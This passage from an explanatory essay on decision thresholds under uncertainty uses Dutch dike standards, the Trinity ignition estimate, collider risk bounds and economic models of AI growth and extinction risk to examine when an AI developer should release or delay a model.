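where *α* measures how quickly the probability falls. In the simplest version, the work costs a fixed amount *I*₀ plus *k* per meter, and a flood destroys everything behind the dike, worth *V*. The expected damage is *pV* a year. To cover it forever at an interest rate of *δ*, the government would have to set aside *pV*/*δ* now. The total cost is therefore

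*I*₀ + *kX* + *p*₀*e*^(−*αX*)*V*/*δ*

This is lowest when one more meter would cost exactly as much as the damage it prevents, or *k* = *αpV*/*δ*. The optimal flood probability is then

*p** = *δk*/(*αV*)

The height at which to stop building also depends on the risk removed, here by the last bit of height added. The present flood probability does not appear in the formula. It affects how much the government has to build, but not how safe the finished dike should be. The fixed cost does not appear either, although it could be too high for the project to be worth starting.

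Van Dantzig's cautious values for central Holland included a cost of 42 million guilders per meter of dike raising, 10 billion guilders of property, an *α* of 2.6 and an interest rate of 2% after subtracting economic growth. With these values, the simple formula gives an optimal flood probability of about 1 in 31,000 a year. The existing dikes were 4.25 meters high and had a yearly flood probability of 0.38% on the same assumptions, so they would need to be raised by about 1.8 meters.

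His full calculation also allowed for the dikes slowly sinking and doubled *V* to include human lives and other losses that are hard to price. He thought the authorities, not scientists, should choose that multiplier. Using the most cautious value for every uncertain quantity, he calculated a height of 6.73 meters. He considered that combination too pessimistic and judged about 6 meters sufficient.

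The best height is not very sensitive to errors in the inputs. With an *α* of 2.6, doubling *V* raises it by only 27 centimeters. The flood probability is much more sensitive, since the 73 centimeters between his two heights change it by a factor of almost seven. A choice between release and delay has no intermediate options, so a twofold error in one loss can reverse it.

Van Dantzig also conceded that expected loss may be a poor guide when a society faces too few comparable risks for good and bad luck to average out. He used expected loss mainly to keep the analysis simple.

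The developer can use the same method to choose how long to delay. Suppose each month of delay causes a loss of 0.2 units and halves the remaining risk. The developer should stop delaying when the risk falls to 0.2/(0.693 × 2,000), or about 0.014%, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Starting from 0.101%, that takes about 2.8 months. If each month removes only 10% of the remaining risk, the developer should stop at about 0.095%, after less than three weeks. A catastrophe is equally bad in both cases, but the acceptable risk is more than six times as high in the second because delay reduces the risk more slowly.

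### From the formula to Dutch law

Van Dantzig's work for the government's Delta Committee became the basis for the Dutch flood standards. The law later required protection against water levels with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 in the most densely populated areas, which include Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague. Along the upper Rhine and Meuse, the standard was 1 in 1,250.

Eijgenraam (2006) found in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* that Dutch cost-benefit studies still used the 1956 solution, which returns dikes to the same flood probability after each investment. Eijgenraam called this solution "both incomplete and wrong". According to Eijgenraam's *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, safety standards in a growing economy should instead control the expected yearly loss, and under some conditions keep it within a fixed range. The flood probability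 therefore has to fall as the property behind a dike becomes more valuable.

The simple formula already suggests this, because it sets *p*\**V* equal to *δk*/*α*, which doesn't change as *V* grows. Van Dantzig included economic growth in the expected damage, but he assumed that later generations would only replace the height lost to sinking. If wealth grows by 2% a year, it doubles in about 35 years. The optimal flood probability then halves, and the dikes must be raised about 27 centimeters, plus any height lost to sinking. For the same reason, an AI developer that never revises its threshold will become too permissive if the possible losses grow faster than the cost of delay.

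Since 2017, Dutch standards have combined cost-benefit analysis with a minimum level of protection, under which nobody living behind a dike should face more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of dying in a flood. Without this minimum, cost-benefit analysis could justify weak dikes around thinly populated areas because total losses there would be small.

### Running the rule backwards

Someone who sets a threshold of *t* is treating a miss as (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm, or about 1/*t* times for a small *t*. If holding back removes only a fraction *r* of the risk, the implied ratio rises to about 1/(*rt*). A single decision only puts a limit on the ratio. For example, someone who releases at a risk of 0.1% is acting as if the ratio were below 1,000, but it could be 10 or 900.

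Working backward from a threshold to the losses it implies can show whether it is consistent with the values behind it. If dikes cost the same per meter in two areas and extra height is equally effective, standards of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,250 imply that the first area has eight times as much to lose. Officials could compare that ratio with the value of property in the two areas, though rivers and the sea behave differently.

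*Safety cases for frontier AI* used an illustrative limit of 1 in 10 million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If the event killed exactly 1,000 and withdrawing the system removed the risk, the losses alone would justify this limit only if a year of using the system were worth 1/10,000 of a life. With a million deaths, the figure would be a tenth of a life. Few people would value a widely used AI system so little, so a limit this strict needs another justification, such as a right not to be exposed to the risk or an allowance for many systems operating at once.

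### The "three in a million" before Trinity

The best-known threshold for a global catastrophe comes from an interview with Arthur Compton about the first nuclear test, which the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. According to her article, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculations put the chance slightly lower.

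Buck's account therefore contains a threshold and an estimate just below it. Later writers confused the two. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited the threshold, three in a million, as the probability itself. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, changed the figure to "one in three million", which The Guardian also gave. Tegmark's "Compton constant" is an estimate, so an AI company that calculated it would still need a threshold to make a decision.

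If stopping the project would have removed the whole risk, a threshold of three in a million implies that destroying the Earth is about 333,000 times as bad as stopping. The inverted figure, one in three million, would imply a ratio of 3 million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. If their deaths were the only loss in a catastrophe, a threshold of three in a million implies that stopping would have been about as bad as 7,000 deaths. That is very low, given that Compton thought the decision might determine who won a war that killed tens of millions. He may have thought extinction was far worse than the deaths of everyone then alive, or he may never have compared the losses in this way.

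Elsewhere in the interview, Buck quotes Compton as saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Taken literally, this means that no probability above zero is acceptable, and no finite loss ratio can produce a threshold of zero.

The implied ratio also depends on what Germany would have done, because a German bomb could ignite the air if an American one could. If stopping the American project would have removed only half the risk, the ratio would be about 667,000. Germany surrendered before the Trinity test in July 1945, which changed both the loss from stopping and the amount of risk that stopping would remove.

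There is little evidence that anyone calculated a probability just below three in a million. In *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Wiescher and Langanke (2024) describe a meeting in the summer of 1942 at which, by Compton's later account, he and Robert Oppenheimer concluded that they needed further experiments to rule out a runaway reaction. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, estimated that the danger was very low. But before Trinity, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

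Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the technical case in a classified report in 1946, a year after the test. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation. Where they were unsure, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nuclei would fuse about as often as their size allowed. The losses still always exceeded the gains. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called a safety factor, fell as low as about 1.6, but only at temperatures far beyond what the bombs of the time could produce.

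Converting a safety factor into a probability requires knowing how uncertain the factor is. Suppose 1.6 had been a central estimate, with an error that followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance that gains exceeded losses would be three in a million only if the physicists knew the ratio to within about 19% with 90% confidence. They had no measurements to support such precision, and 1.6 was a pessimistic figure for a temperature they did not expect to reach. The report concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

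Bethe replied to Dudley that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", as Inside Science reports. He also said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and he told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations. Bethe's argument could still have contained a mistake, and in the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the missing quantities. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

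## Putting numbers on the losses

A loss ratio compares two losses in the same unit, but a catastrophe destroys things with no market price. Economists usually start from the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay to reduce small risks of their own death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses $10 million as a typical value for a 40-year-old American, and U.S. regulators use similar figures.

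Suppose the developer's delay costs $5 billion. The threshold then depends on which losses the developer counts:

| Lives lost in the catastrophe | Loss at $10 million each | Loss ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| Everyone now alive (8 billion) | $80 quadrillion | 16 million | 1 in 16 million |
| Future generations as well (10¹⁷) | $10²⁴ | 200 trillion | 1 in 200 trillion |

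The first row matches the running example. The other two rows are both about human extinction and differ only in whether people who would be born later count. That choice changes the threshold by a factor of more than 12 million. Kent's rough estimate of 10¹⁷ future lives assumes that 10 billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years and that each lives for 100 years.

The developer's 0.101% is the probability of an attack that kills at least 100,000 people, so it should be multiplied by the average loss over all such attacks, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out. If 90% of them killed 100,000 people and 10% killed 10 million, the average would be 1.09 million deaths, although a typical attack would kill far fewer. If every attack killed exactly 100,000, the threshold would be 0.5% and the developer should release. But if 1 attack in 1,000 led to extinction,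 that alone would add about 16 units to the previous expected loss from release of 2.02 units.

A price per life inferred from small personal risks may not apply to everyone on Earth. At $10 million a life, the 0.1% cut in extinction risk that Gowers considers is worth $80 trillion, or $10,000 per person, which is more than many people earn in a year. The price of a life therefore has to come partly from a judgment about how much lives should count, not only from what people can pay.

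### Expected deaths from a collider

Kent converted the bounds in the collider safety reports into expected deaths. With about 6 billion people alive, Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 in 100 million allows up to 120 expected deaths over RHIC's ten years. The weakest bound in Jaffe and colleagues' revised review, 1 in 100,000, allows 60,000.

Álvaro De Rújula, who helped derive the first of these bounds, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent answers that the government would never have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people, which averages 120 deaths, is at least as bad if each additional death is at least as bad as the one before and society does not prefer gambling with lives to a certain loss of the same average size.

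Kent based his acceptable limit for extinction risk on British nuclear waste policy, which he interprets as rejecting a yearly risk above 1 in a million of killing about five people. That allows 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Dividing by 6 billion people gives a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year for extinction. Including future generations lowers it to about 1 in 10²².

These limits leave out the value of the experiment. Kent calls this criticism partly fair, since physics research might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that could easily exceed 1 in 10¹⁵. But a laboratory that relies on this argument should say that the benefits justify the risk, not that the risk is negligible. At $10 million a life, 120 expected deaths are a loss of $1.2 billion. If the risk had been as high as Dar and colleagues' bound, a delay that removed it would have been worth up to that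 amount.

The risk was probably far lower than the bound, and Kent notes that it is zero if current theory is correct. He treats the bound as the probability only to ask whether the bound is reassuring by itself. He shows that it is not, but he does not show that RHIC should have been stopped.

Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a more lenient test, which accepts an artificial extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly 1 in a billion a year. Dar and colleagues' bound comes to 2 in a billion a year, so it narrowly fails even this test. Kent also rejects the reasoning behind the test, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself on the grounds that many more people die of natural causes.

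Kent's own risk limits are hard to apply because no safety argument is reliable enough to establish a risk below 1 in 10¹⁵. A strict regulator would therefore have to forbid every experiment with a plausible mechanism for disaster. Kent accepts that some experiments might have to wait or never happen, but he thinks more research could have lowered the risk bounds for RHIC considerably.

### Growth lost through delay

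Delay can also cost society much more than the revenue a company loses. Jones asks how long society should run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, a figure he made up for illustration.

By his figures, a year of an American's life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average American's annual consumption. A 1% risk of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing about 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so starting the AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and life becomes relatively more valuable, so they should turn the AI off when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

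How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and the AI should run for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, with a total extinction risk of 33%. Under a more risk-averse utility function, where each doubling adds half as much as the previous one, the AI should run for only 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the AI should not be started under either function, because the risk costs 12% of a year's consumption from the beginning.

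Jones also considers a single gamble, in which society either accepts a one-time risk of extinction or never uses the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. The coefficient of risk aversion is 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for the more cautious function above:

| Risk aversion | Growth rises from 2% to 10% | Same, and the death rate halves | Infinite consumption at once | Same, and the death rate halves |
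|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The acceptable risk for infinite consumption is only 7.1% because well-being has an upper limit in this case. If a year of life today is worth 6, a year with infinite consumption is worth only 7. The gain is one-seventh of that total, which would justify a risk of about 14% if consumption otherwise stayed at today's level. But ordinary growth would eventually provide half of the discounted gain without AI, which halves the acceptable risk.

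Longer lives raise the cutoffs so much because extra years of life don't lose value as they add up, the way extra consumption does. If AI doesn't reduce deaths, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as the planner stops discounting, since extinction destroys an endless future. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can instead rise above 90%. That result assumes a constant birth rate, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler case with a fixed number of births and lives twice as long, Jones finds a limit of 50%.

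These cutoffs depend heavily on the planner's values. Jones's planner considers a 10% chance of extinction no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. A commenter on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* objects that the model leaves out the real arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues risky options. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that a planner who discounts the future might accept growth that ends in certain extinction. At a 3% discount rate, benefits more than 100 years away make up only 5% of the value of a constant stream of benefits.

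The cutoffs are also based on comparing using AI with never using it. A short delay loses only part of the gains, so the risk worth accepting to avoid that delay is much smaller.

### Deaths that earlier progress might prevent

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the cost of delay in lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, could cure disease and reverse aging. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If everyone's yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Suppose launching a superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone. It increases average remaining life when

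(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the cutoff is 33%.

Like Jones's cutoffs, these compare launching with never launching. They leave out the option of launching later, which can make AI safer, though about 1 person in 40 dies during each year of waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting time for different starting risks. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about 8 months when the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. In both cases, the risk at launch is about 19%. Discounting future years of life at 3% lengthens these waits to 2.6 and 11.3 years and lowers the risk at launch to about 15%. If research removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year and there is no discounting, launching immediately is best in the model from either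 starting risk, because waiting would lose more lives than it saved.

The old, the sick and people whose lives are going badly gain most from an early launch. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation, and notes that including them could justify very long delays. He warns that his results are not policy recommendations.

The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that this warning is not enough, because an author is responsible for which perspective he chooses to publish first, especially if politicians may act on it. He adds that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000, and that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a defender replies that the interests of people alive today can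 be one part of a broader moral view and are worth studying separately.

That defense of the calculation is reasonable, but the 97% still depends on a lifespan of 1,400 years, which no medicine has come close to providing. Häggström's guess about what people would refuse is also not based on a survey. Even so, a government that acts for existing people should care what risks they would accept, and it cannot learn that from average lifespan alone.

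The possibility of preventing deaths could change the developer's decision. At $10 million per death, 170,000 deaths are a loss of $1.7 trillion, or 340 units. If delay has even a 1% chance of postponing such cures by a day, the expected loss from delay rises from 1 unit to 4.4, and release becomes better. If the developer also includes the 1 in 1,000 chance that an attack leads to extinction, the expected loss from release rises to about 18 units, and delay is better again. Nobody has tested either assumption, and a developer that includes speculative losses on only one side can justify whichever action it already prefers.

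### Losses with no upper limit

Expected loss may not be finite. Suppose a loss ten times as large is always a tenth as likely. Losses of about 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units then each add the same amount to the expected loss, and the total has no limit if losses can be arbitrarily large. If a loss ten times as large is instead a twentieth as likely, each larger size adds half as much as the one before, and the total is finite.

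In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman showed that the expected loss from climate change can be infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate might respond to greenhouse gases, so they are unsure how widely the possible outcomes vary. Allowing for that uncertainty gives extreme outcomes a "fat tail", in which their probability falls slowly as they get worse. With a standard utility function in which well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, these outcomes can make the expected loss infinite.

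An infinite expected loss can't be used to compare policies, so it doesn't imply that society should spend everything on prevention. Even if a policy halves the probability of every disaster, the expected loss is still infinite. Weitzman avoided the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on a value for the survival of civilization. The result depends strongly on that minimum.

William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Its utility function implies that people would pay almost anything to avoid a vanishingly small chance of zero consumption, but people do not behave that way. Society can also learn about a climate disaster and change course before the worst happens.

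The utility function is least believable near zero consumption, where it matters most. Jones's more cautious function, which has the same shape there, implies that life on less than a seventh of average American consumption, about $5,700 a year, is worse than death. Billions of people live on less, and few would agree. But Nordhaus's point about learning is less reassuring when a disaster is sudden, and rejecting one utility function doesn't show that the true losses are small.

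Even a finite loss can lead to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability determines the decision. With future generations included, a 1 in a trillion chance of extinction adds 200 units to the expected loss from release, about a hundred times as much as the risk of an attack adds. An equally small chance that delay leads to extinction would add just as much to the expected loss from delay.

One remedy is a utility function with an upper limit on losses. Suppose *N* deaths count as *N* × *B*/(*N* + *B*), where *B* is 16 billion. A million deaths count as about a million, but the deaths of everyone now alive count as 5.3 billion, and 10¹⁷ lives lost count as 16 billion. Including future generations then triples the loss instead of multiplying it by 12.5 million. The drawback is that each additional death counts for less as more people die, which contradicts Kent's assumption. Someone with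 these values would be indifferent between certainly losing 8 billion lives and a 1 in 3 chance of losing 10¹⁷.

Another remedy is to ignore probabilities below a cutoff. In the 18th century the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. But the developer could split its 0.101% risk into 20 kinds of attack, each with a probability of about 0.005%, and ignore them all. A cutoff also lets small risks accumulate. If each of 1,000 releases has an independent 0.009% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 8.6%.

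A decision-maker can also cap the loss directly. If the cap is the value of everyone now alive, the threshold for a $5 billion delay never falls below 1 in 16 million. But any loss beyond the cap then counts for nothing. Kent asks whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone, and this cap implies that it would not. One advantage of a cap is that readers of a published decision can see exactly what it leaves out and recalculate the threshold with a different one.

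### Whose losses count

A developer that counts only its own losses can make the wrong choice for society even if its arithmetic is correct. Suppose a delay costs the developer $2 billion in profit and its customers $3 billion. The developer is worth $500 billion, and bankruptcy limits its losses to that amount, even if the developer causes $10 trillion of harm.

| Whose losses | Loss from delay | Loss from catastrophe | Loss ratio | Threshold |
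|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | $2 billion | $500 billion | 250 | 0.4% |
| Society's, including the developer's | $5 billion | $10 trillion | 2,000 | 0.05% |

The developer bears 40% of the cost of delay but only 5% of the cost of a catastrophe, so its threshold is eight times society's. At a risk of 0.101%, the developer gains about $1.5 billion on average by releasing the model, while society loses about $5.1 billion.

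A court could not correct this by ordering the developer to pay for the harm afterward, because the developer can pay only $500 billion. A fee of about $6.6 billion before release would make the two calculations give the same answer. The fee is the average harm to everyone else, $9.6 billion, minus the $3 billion customers gain from having the model on time. A regulator that sets such a fee must still estimate the probability, and the developer has a reason to argue for a low one.

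A company can also be too cautious. If an accident would ruin its reputation but do little harm to anyone else, the company may hold back a product that society would be better off having.

Executives' interest in surviving does little to protect everyone else from extinction. An executive who values their own life at $1 billion and would earn $10 million from releasing on time has a loss ratio of 100 and a threshold of 1%, whereas counting everyone now alive gave a threshold of 1 in 16 million. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Safety techniques might therefore fail to reduce the total risk if they persuade such people to launch sooner.

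Competition can widen the gap. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each bear only part of the danger their speed creates. With illustrative inputs, the companies race through a period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the probability is about 4%. This rule still counts only the companies' own losses, so it leaves out losses to everyone else.

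The physicists and administrators who judged RHIC safe also chose the standard for judging it, which Kent considered a mistake. He wanted society to agree on acceptable limits well before any risky experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in it. By the same reasoning, somebody other than the developer would have to choose the loss ratio for an AI release, preferably before anyone knew which decision it would lead to.

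## Choosing when the probability is known only as a range

The developer needs a mean probability to compare expected losses, but it may refuse to give one. Suppose it will say only that the probability of catastrophe lies between 0.001% and 1%, without saying which values are likelier. The expected loss from release is then between 0.02 and 20 units, and the loss from delay is 1 unit. Economists and statisticians have proposed several rules for such cases. Most of them lead to delay here, but they give different results when the range is narrower.

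### The worst case

Under Abraham Wald's rule, the developer chooses the action whose worst expected loss is smallest. The worst expected loss is 20 units for release and 1 for delay, so the developer should delay. Economists call the rule maximin because, when outcomes are gains instead of losses, it means choosing the action with the highest minimum expected gain.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) derives the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. One condition, uncertainty aversion, is that someone who likes two bets equally should like a mixture of them at least as much. For example, a bet on red and a bet on black may seem equally good in Ellsberg's urn with unknown proportions. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if they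 had a set of probabilities and judged each action by the one least favorable to it.

The set of probabilities in this theorem comes from the person's choices, not directly from evidence. A developer that acts as if the probability can't exceed 0.04% may have good evidence, or it may be less cautious. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, consider this mixing of evidence and caution a drawback for public policy, where scientists should supply the facts and officials should supply the values.

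The rule also uses only the top of the range. If the developer lowered the top from 1% to 0.08%, the worst case for release would be 1.6 units. Under the rule, the developer should still delay, even though about three-fifths of the range would be below the 0.05% threshold.

### The largest regret

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimizing the largest possible regret instead. An action's regret is its expected loss minus that of the best action at the same probability. If the probability is 1%, releasing has a regret of 20 − 1 = 19 units. If it is 0.001%, delaying has a regret of 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 units. These are the largest possible regrets for each action, so the developer should delay. With only these two actions, the rule is equivalent to delaying if the midpoint of the range is above the threshold. The midpoint here is about 0.5%, ten times the threshold.

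Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, defends this rule because an action with a small maximum regret is never far from the best one. He also shows that a planner can often do better by mixing. If the developer releases with probability *s*, its regret is 19*s* when the risk is 1% and 0.98 × (1 − *s*) when the risk is 0.001%. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at

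*s* = 0.98/(19 + 0.98), or about 4.9%

Mixing reduces the maximum regret only from 0.98 to 0.93 units. It also requires the developer to choose by lottery, which few regulators would accept.

Manski usually means a different kind of mixing, in which a planner gives one treatment to part of a population and another to the rest. The developer could do this with a staged release to 4.9% of users. This gives the same result as the lottery only if the danger is proportional to the share of users who have the model. If one malicious user among the first 4.9% is enough to create the whole 1% risk, the developer faces the full 20 units of expected loss and still loses 0.95 units by making everyone else wait. Its maximum regret is then 19.95, worse than for a full release. But if the developer can choose trustworthy users first, a staged release could be much safer than the lottery.

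Some people object that splitting a population means treating similar people differently. Manski replies that everyone starts with the same chance of getting each treatment. That equal chance doesn't help people who never use the model but could die in the attack.

A more technical weakness is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the developer could also release a more powerful version, which would gain 18.5 units if the risk is at the bottom of the range and have an expected loss of 1,000 if it is at the top. Missing that gain raises the maximum regret from delay to 19.5 units, while the maximum for ordinary release stays at 19. If the developer doesn't use a lottery, it should now make the ordinary release, even though it has learned nothing new about that release's danger.

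### A weight on the worst case

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of the worst and best cases. If *w* is the weight on the worst case, the developer should release only if

20*w* + 0.02 × (1 − *w*) < 1

which is true if *w* is below about 4.9%. A weight of 100% gives the worst-case rule. When the range is narrower, the rules can disagree:

| Rule | Range from 0.001% to 1% | Range from 0.001% to 0.08% |
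|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Delay (20 units for release, 1 for delay) | Delay (1.6 for release, 1 for delay) |
| Largest regret, without mixing | Delay (19 for release, 0.98 for delay) | Release (0.6 for release, 0.98 for delay) |
| Hurwicz | Release if the weight is below 4.9% | Release if the weight is below 62% |

The 4.9% matches the break-even credence in the second model found earlier. But the weight measures pessimism, not credence, because it applies to whichever end of the range is worse for the action being considered. For an insurance policy that pays 100 units after a catastrophe, the worst case is a low probability. A developer with a weight of 4% would therefore value the policy at 0.96 units, as if the probability were 0.96%. The same developer would decide whether to release as if the probability were about 0.04%. Evidence about the model also can't determine what the weight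 should be.

### Averaging with an aversion to spread

*A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) describes a method that uses the whole range. The decision-maker weights each probability by how likely they believe it is to be correct, calculates the expected result under each, applies a curve that makes bad results count for more, and then takes the weighted average. The curve represents how much the decision-maker dislikes not knowing the probability.

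The developer who squared its expected losses earlier was using a rule of this kind. A higher power than the square makes it more cautious. The table shows how much credence in the 1% risk is enough to justify delay if the rest is on 0.001%:

| Power applied to each expected loss | Credence above which the developer should delay |
|---|---|
| 1 (no aversion to spread) | 4.9% |
| 2 | 0.25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% |
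| Limit as the power grows | Anything above zero |

The last row is the worst-case rule, which Klibanoff and colleagues describe as the limit of their own rule under infinite aversion to ambiguity.

The main problem with this rule, which Bradley and colleagues also raise, is that it needs precise weights, which the developer refused to supply. The power is also hard to justify, and raising it from 1 to 2 makes the developer about twenty times as strict. The economist Larry Epstein argued in 2010 that thought experiments like Ellsberg's cast doubt on the rule's separation of beliefs from attitudes. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply to him, argues that the rule handles these thought experiments without difficulty.

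### More confidence when more is at stake

Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, imagines a regional governor who must decide whether to allow a factory. Experts disagree about the probability that its fumes will reach nearby crops, but the governor thinks it reasonable to put it at no more than 1 in 100,000 and approves the factory. The project falls through, and another developer proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. The probability that its pollen will reach other crops is the same, but both the benefits and the possible harm are a thousand times as large. The governor now hesitates to rely on the estimate.

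Hill turns this into a governor's decision about two bets on a ball drawn from an urn. The urn contains a million balls, at least 990,000 of them blue and the rest red. Advisers who haven't counted them think at most ten are red. The small bet wins $10,000 on blue and loses $1 million on red. The large bet multiplies both amounts by a thousand. If the governor relies on the advisers, the small bet is worth at least $9,989.90 on average. If the governor relies only on what is certain, up to 10,000 balls could be red, and the large bet could lose $100,000 on average. A governor might reasonably accept the small bet and refuse the large one. But someone who applies the worst-case rule to one fixed range must accept both or refuse both, because multiplying every payoff by a thousand doesn't change which action is better.

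Hill's solution is a set of nested probability ranges. The decision-maker has more confidence in the wider ranges and must use a wider one when the stakes are higher. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2019) compares the ranges to circles of scientists, with the leading researchers at the center and the whole scientific community in the outermost circle. A claim that everyone in the largest circle accepts deserves more confidence than one that only the leaders accept.

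The developer's ranges might look like this:

| Confidence | Range | Worst expected loss from release |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.2 units |
| Medium | 0.001% to 0.1% | 2 units |
| High | 0.001% to 1% | 20 units |

Hill's rule depends on the size of the losses as well as their ratio. For a possible catastrophe, the developer should use the widest range, apply the worst-case rule to it, and delay. If every loss were a thousandth as large, low confidence might be enough, and the developer could release. The loss ratio is 2,000 in both cases, so the threshold would be the same under the expected-loss rule.

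If the advisers are right that at most ten balls are red, refusing the large bet out of caution gives up about $10 million on average. The rule also doesn't determine how much confidence a given loss requires. Hill leaves that to the decision-maker's own attitude to caution, so two developers with the same evidence and losses could choose differently.

Bradley and colleagues apply Hill's rule to the IPCC's confidence levels, which can be ranked but not multiplied or averaged. The rule requires only the ranking. In its fifth assessment, the IPCC had medium confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air had less than a 10% chance of eventually warming the world by more than 6°C. Bradley and colleagues suppose, as an illustration, that the same experts have high confidence only that the chance is below 20%. They recommend reporting both figures where the evidence allows, and asking policymakers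 beforehand how much confidence they need.

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* objects to a closely related proposal, arguing that the IPCC could not apply it coherently and might mislead readers. In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) answer a comment that also recommended against adopting the proposal. They describe the proposal as a step toward more systematic use of the IPCC's existing language. In 2017 they acknowledged the difficulty that there is no common scale for confidence, so one group's "high" may be another's "medium". An AI developer that grades its own confidence has the same problem and also has a financial interest in which grade it gives.

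### The precautionary principle

Governments have long had a less formal rule for such cases, the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, United Nations members adopted a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version is compatible with every rule described so far. A stronger version, which prohibits an activity until its supporters show that it is safe, is close to applying the worst-case rule to a wide range of probabilities.

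The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including regulation, because every option carries risks. Under the worst-case rule, the developer can't release until it can exclude every probability above 0.05%. As shown earlier, excluding them with even 95% confidence would take about 6,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe, and a developer that never releases can't build up that record.

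The worst-case rule does not forbid everything, because it selects the action with the least bad worst case unless there is a tie. But its choice can depend on tiny differences between guesses. Suppose delay could also lead to a catastrophe of the same size, because a less careful competitor would release first. If the developer can say only that this probability is at most 1%, the worst case for delay is 1 + 20 = 21 units, and the rule selects release. If the developer lowers the limit to 0.9%, the worst case for delay is 19 units, and the rule selects delay. Nobody could estimate these limits accurately enough to trust either answer. If the losses also have no upper limit, both worst cases can be infinite, and the rule gives no answer.

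One reply is that deep ignorance about every option is a reason to spread effort among them rather than do nothing. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a forum post that summarizes work on investment, explains that dividing money equally among equally uncertain options comes close to maximizing the worst expected result. Doing nothing is one of those options, so it gets only an equal share. This advice is useful for a research budget, but less useful for a model release whose danger doesn't shrink when the developer gives the model to fewer people.

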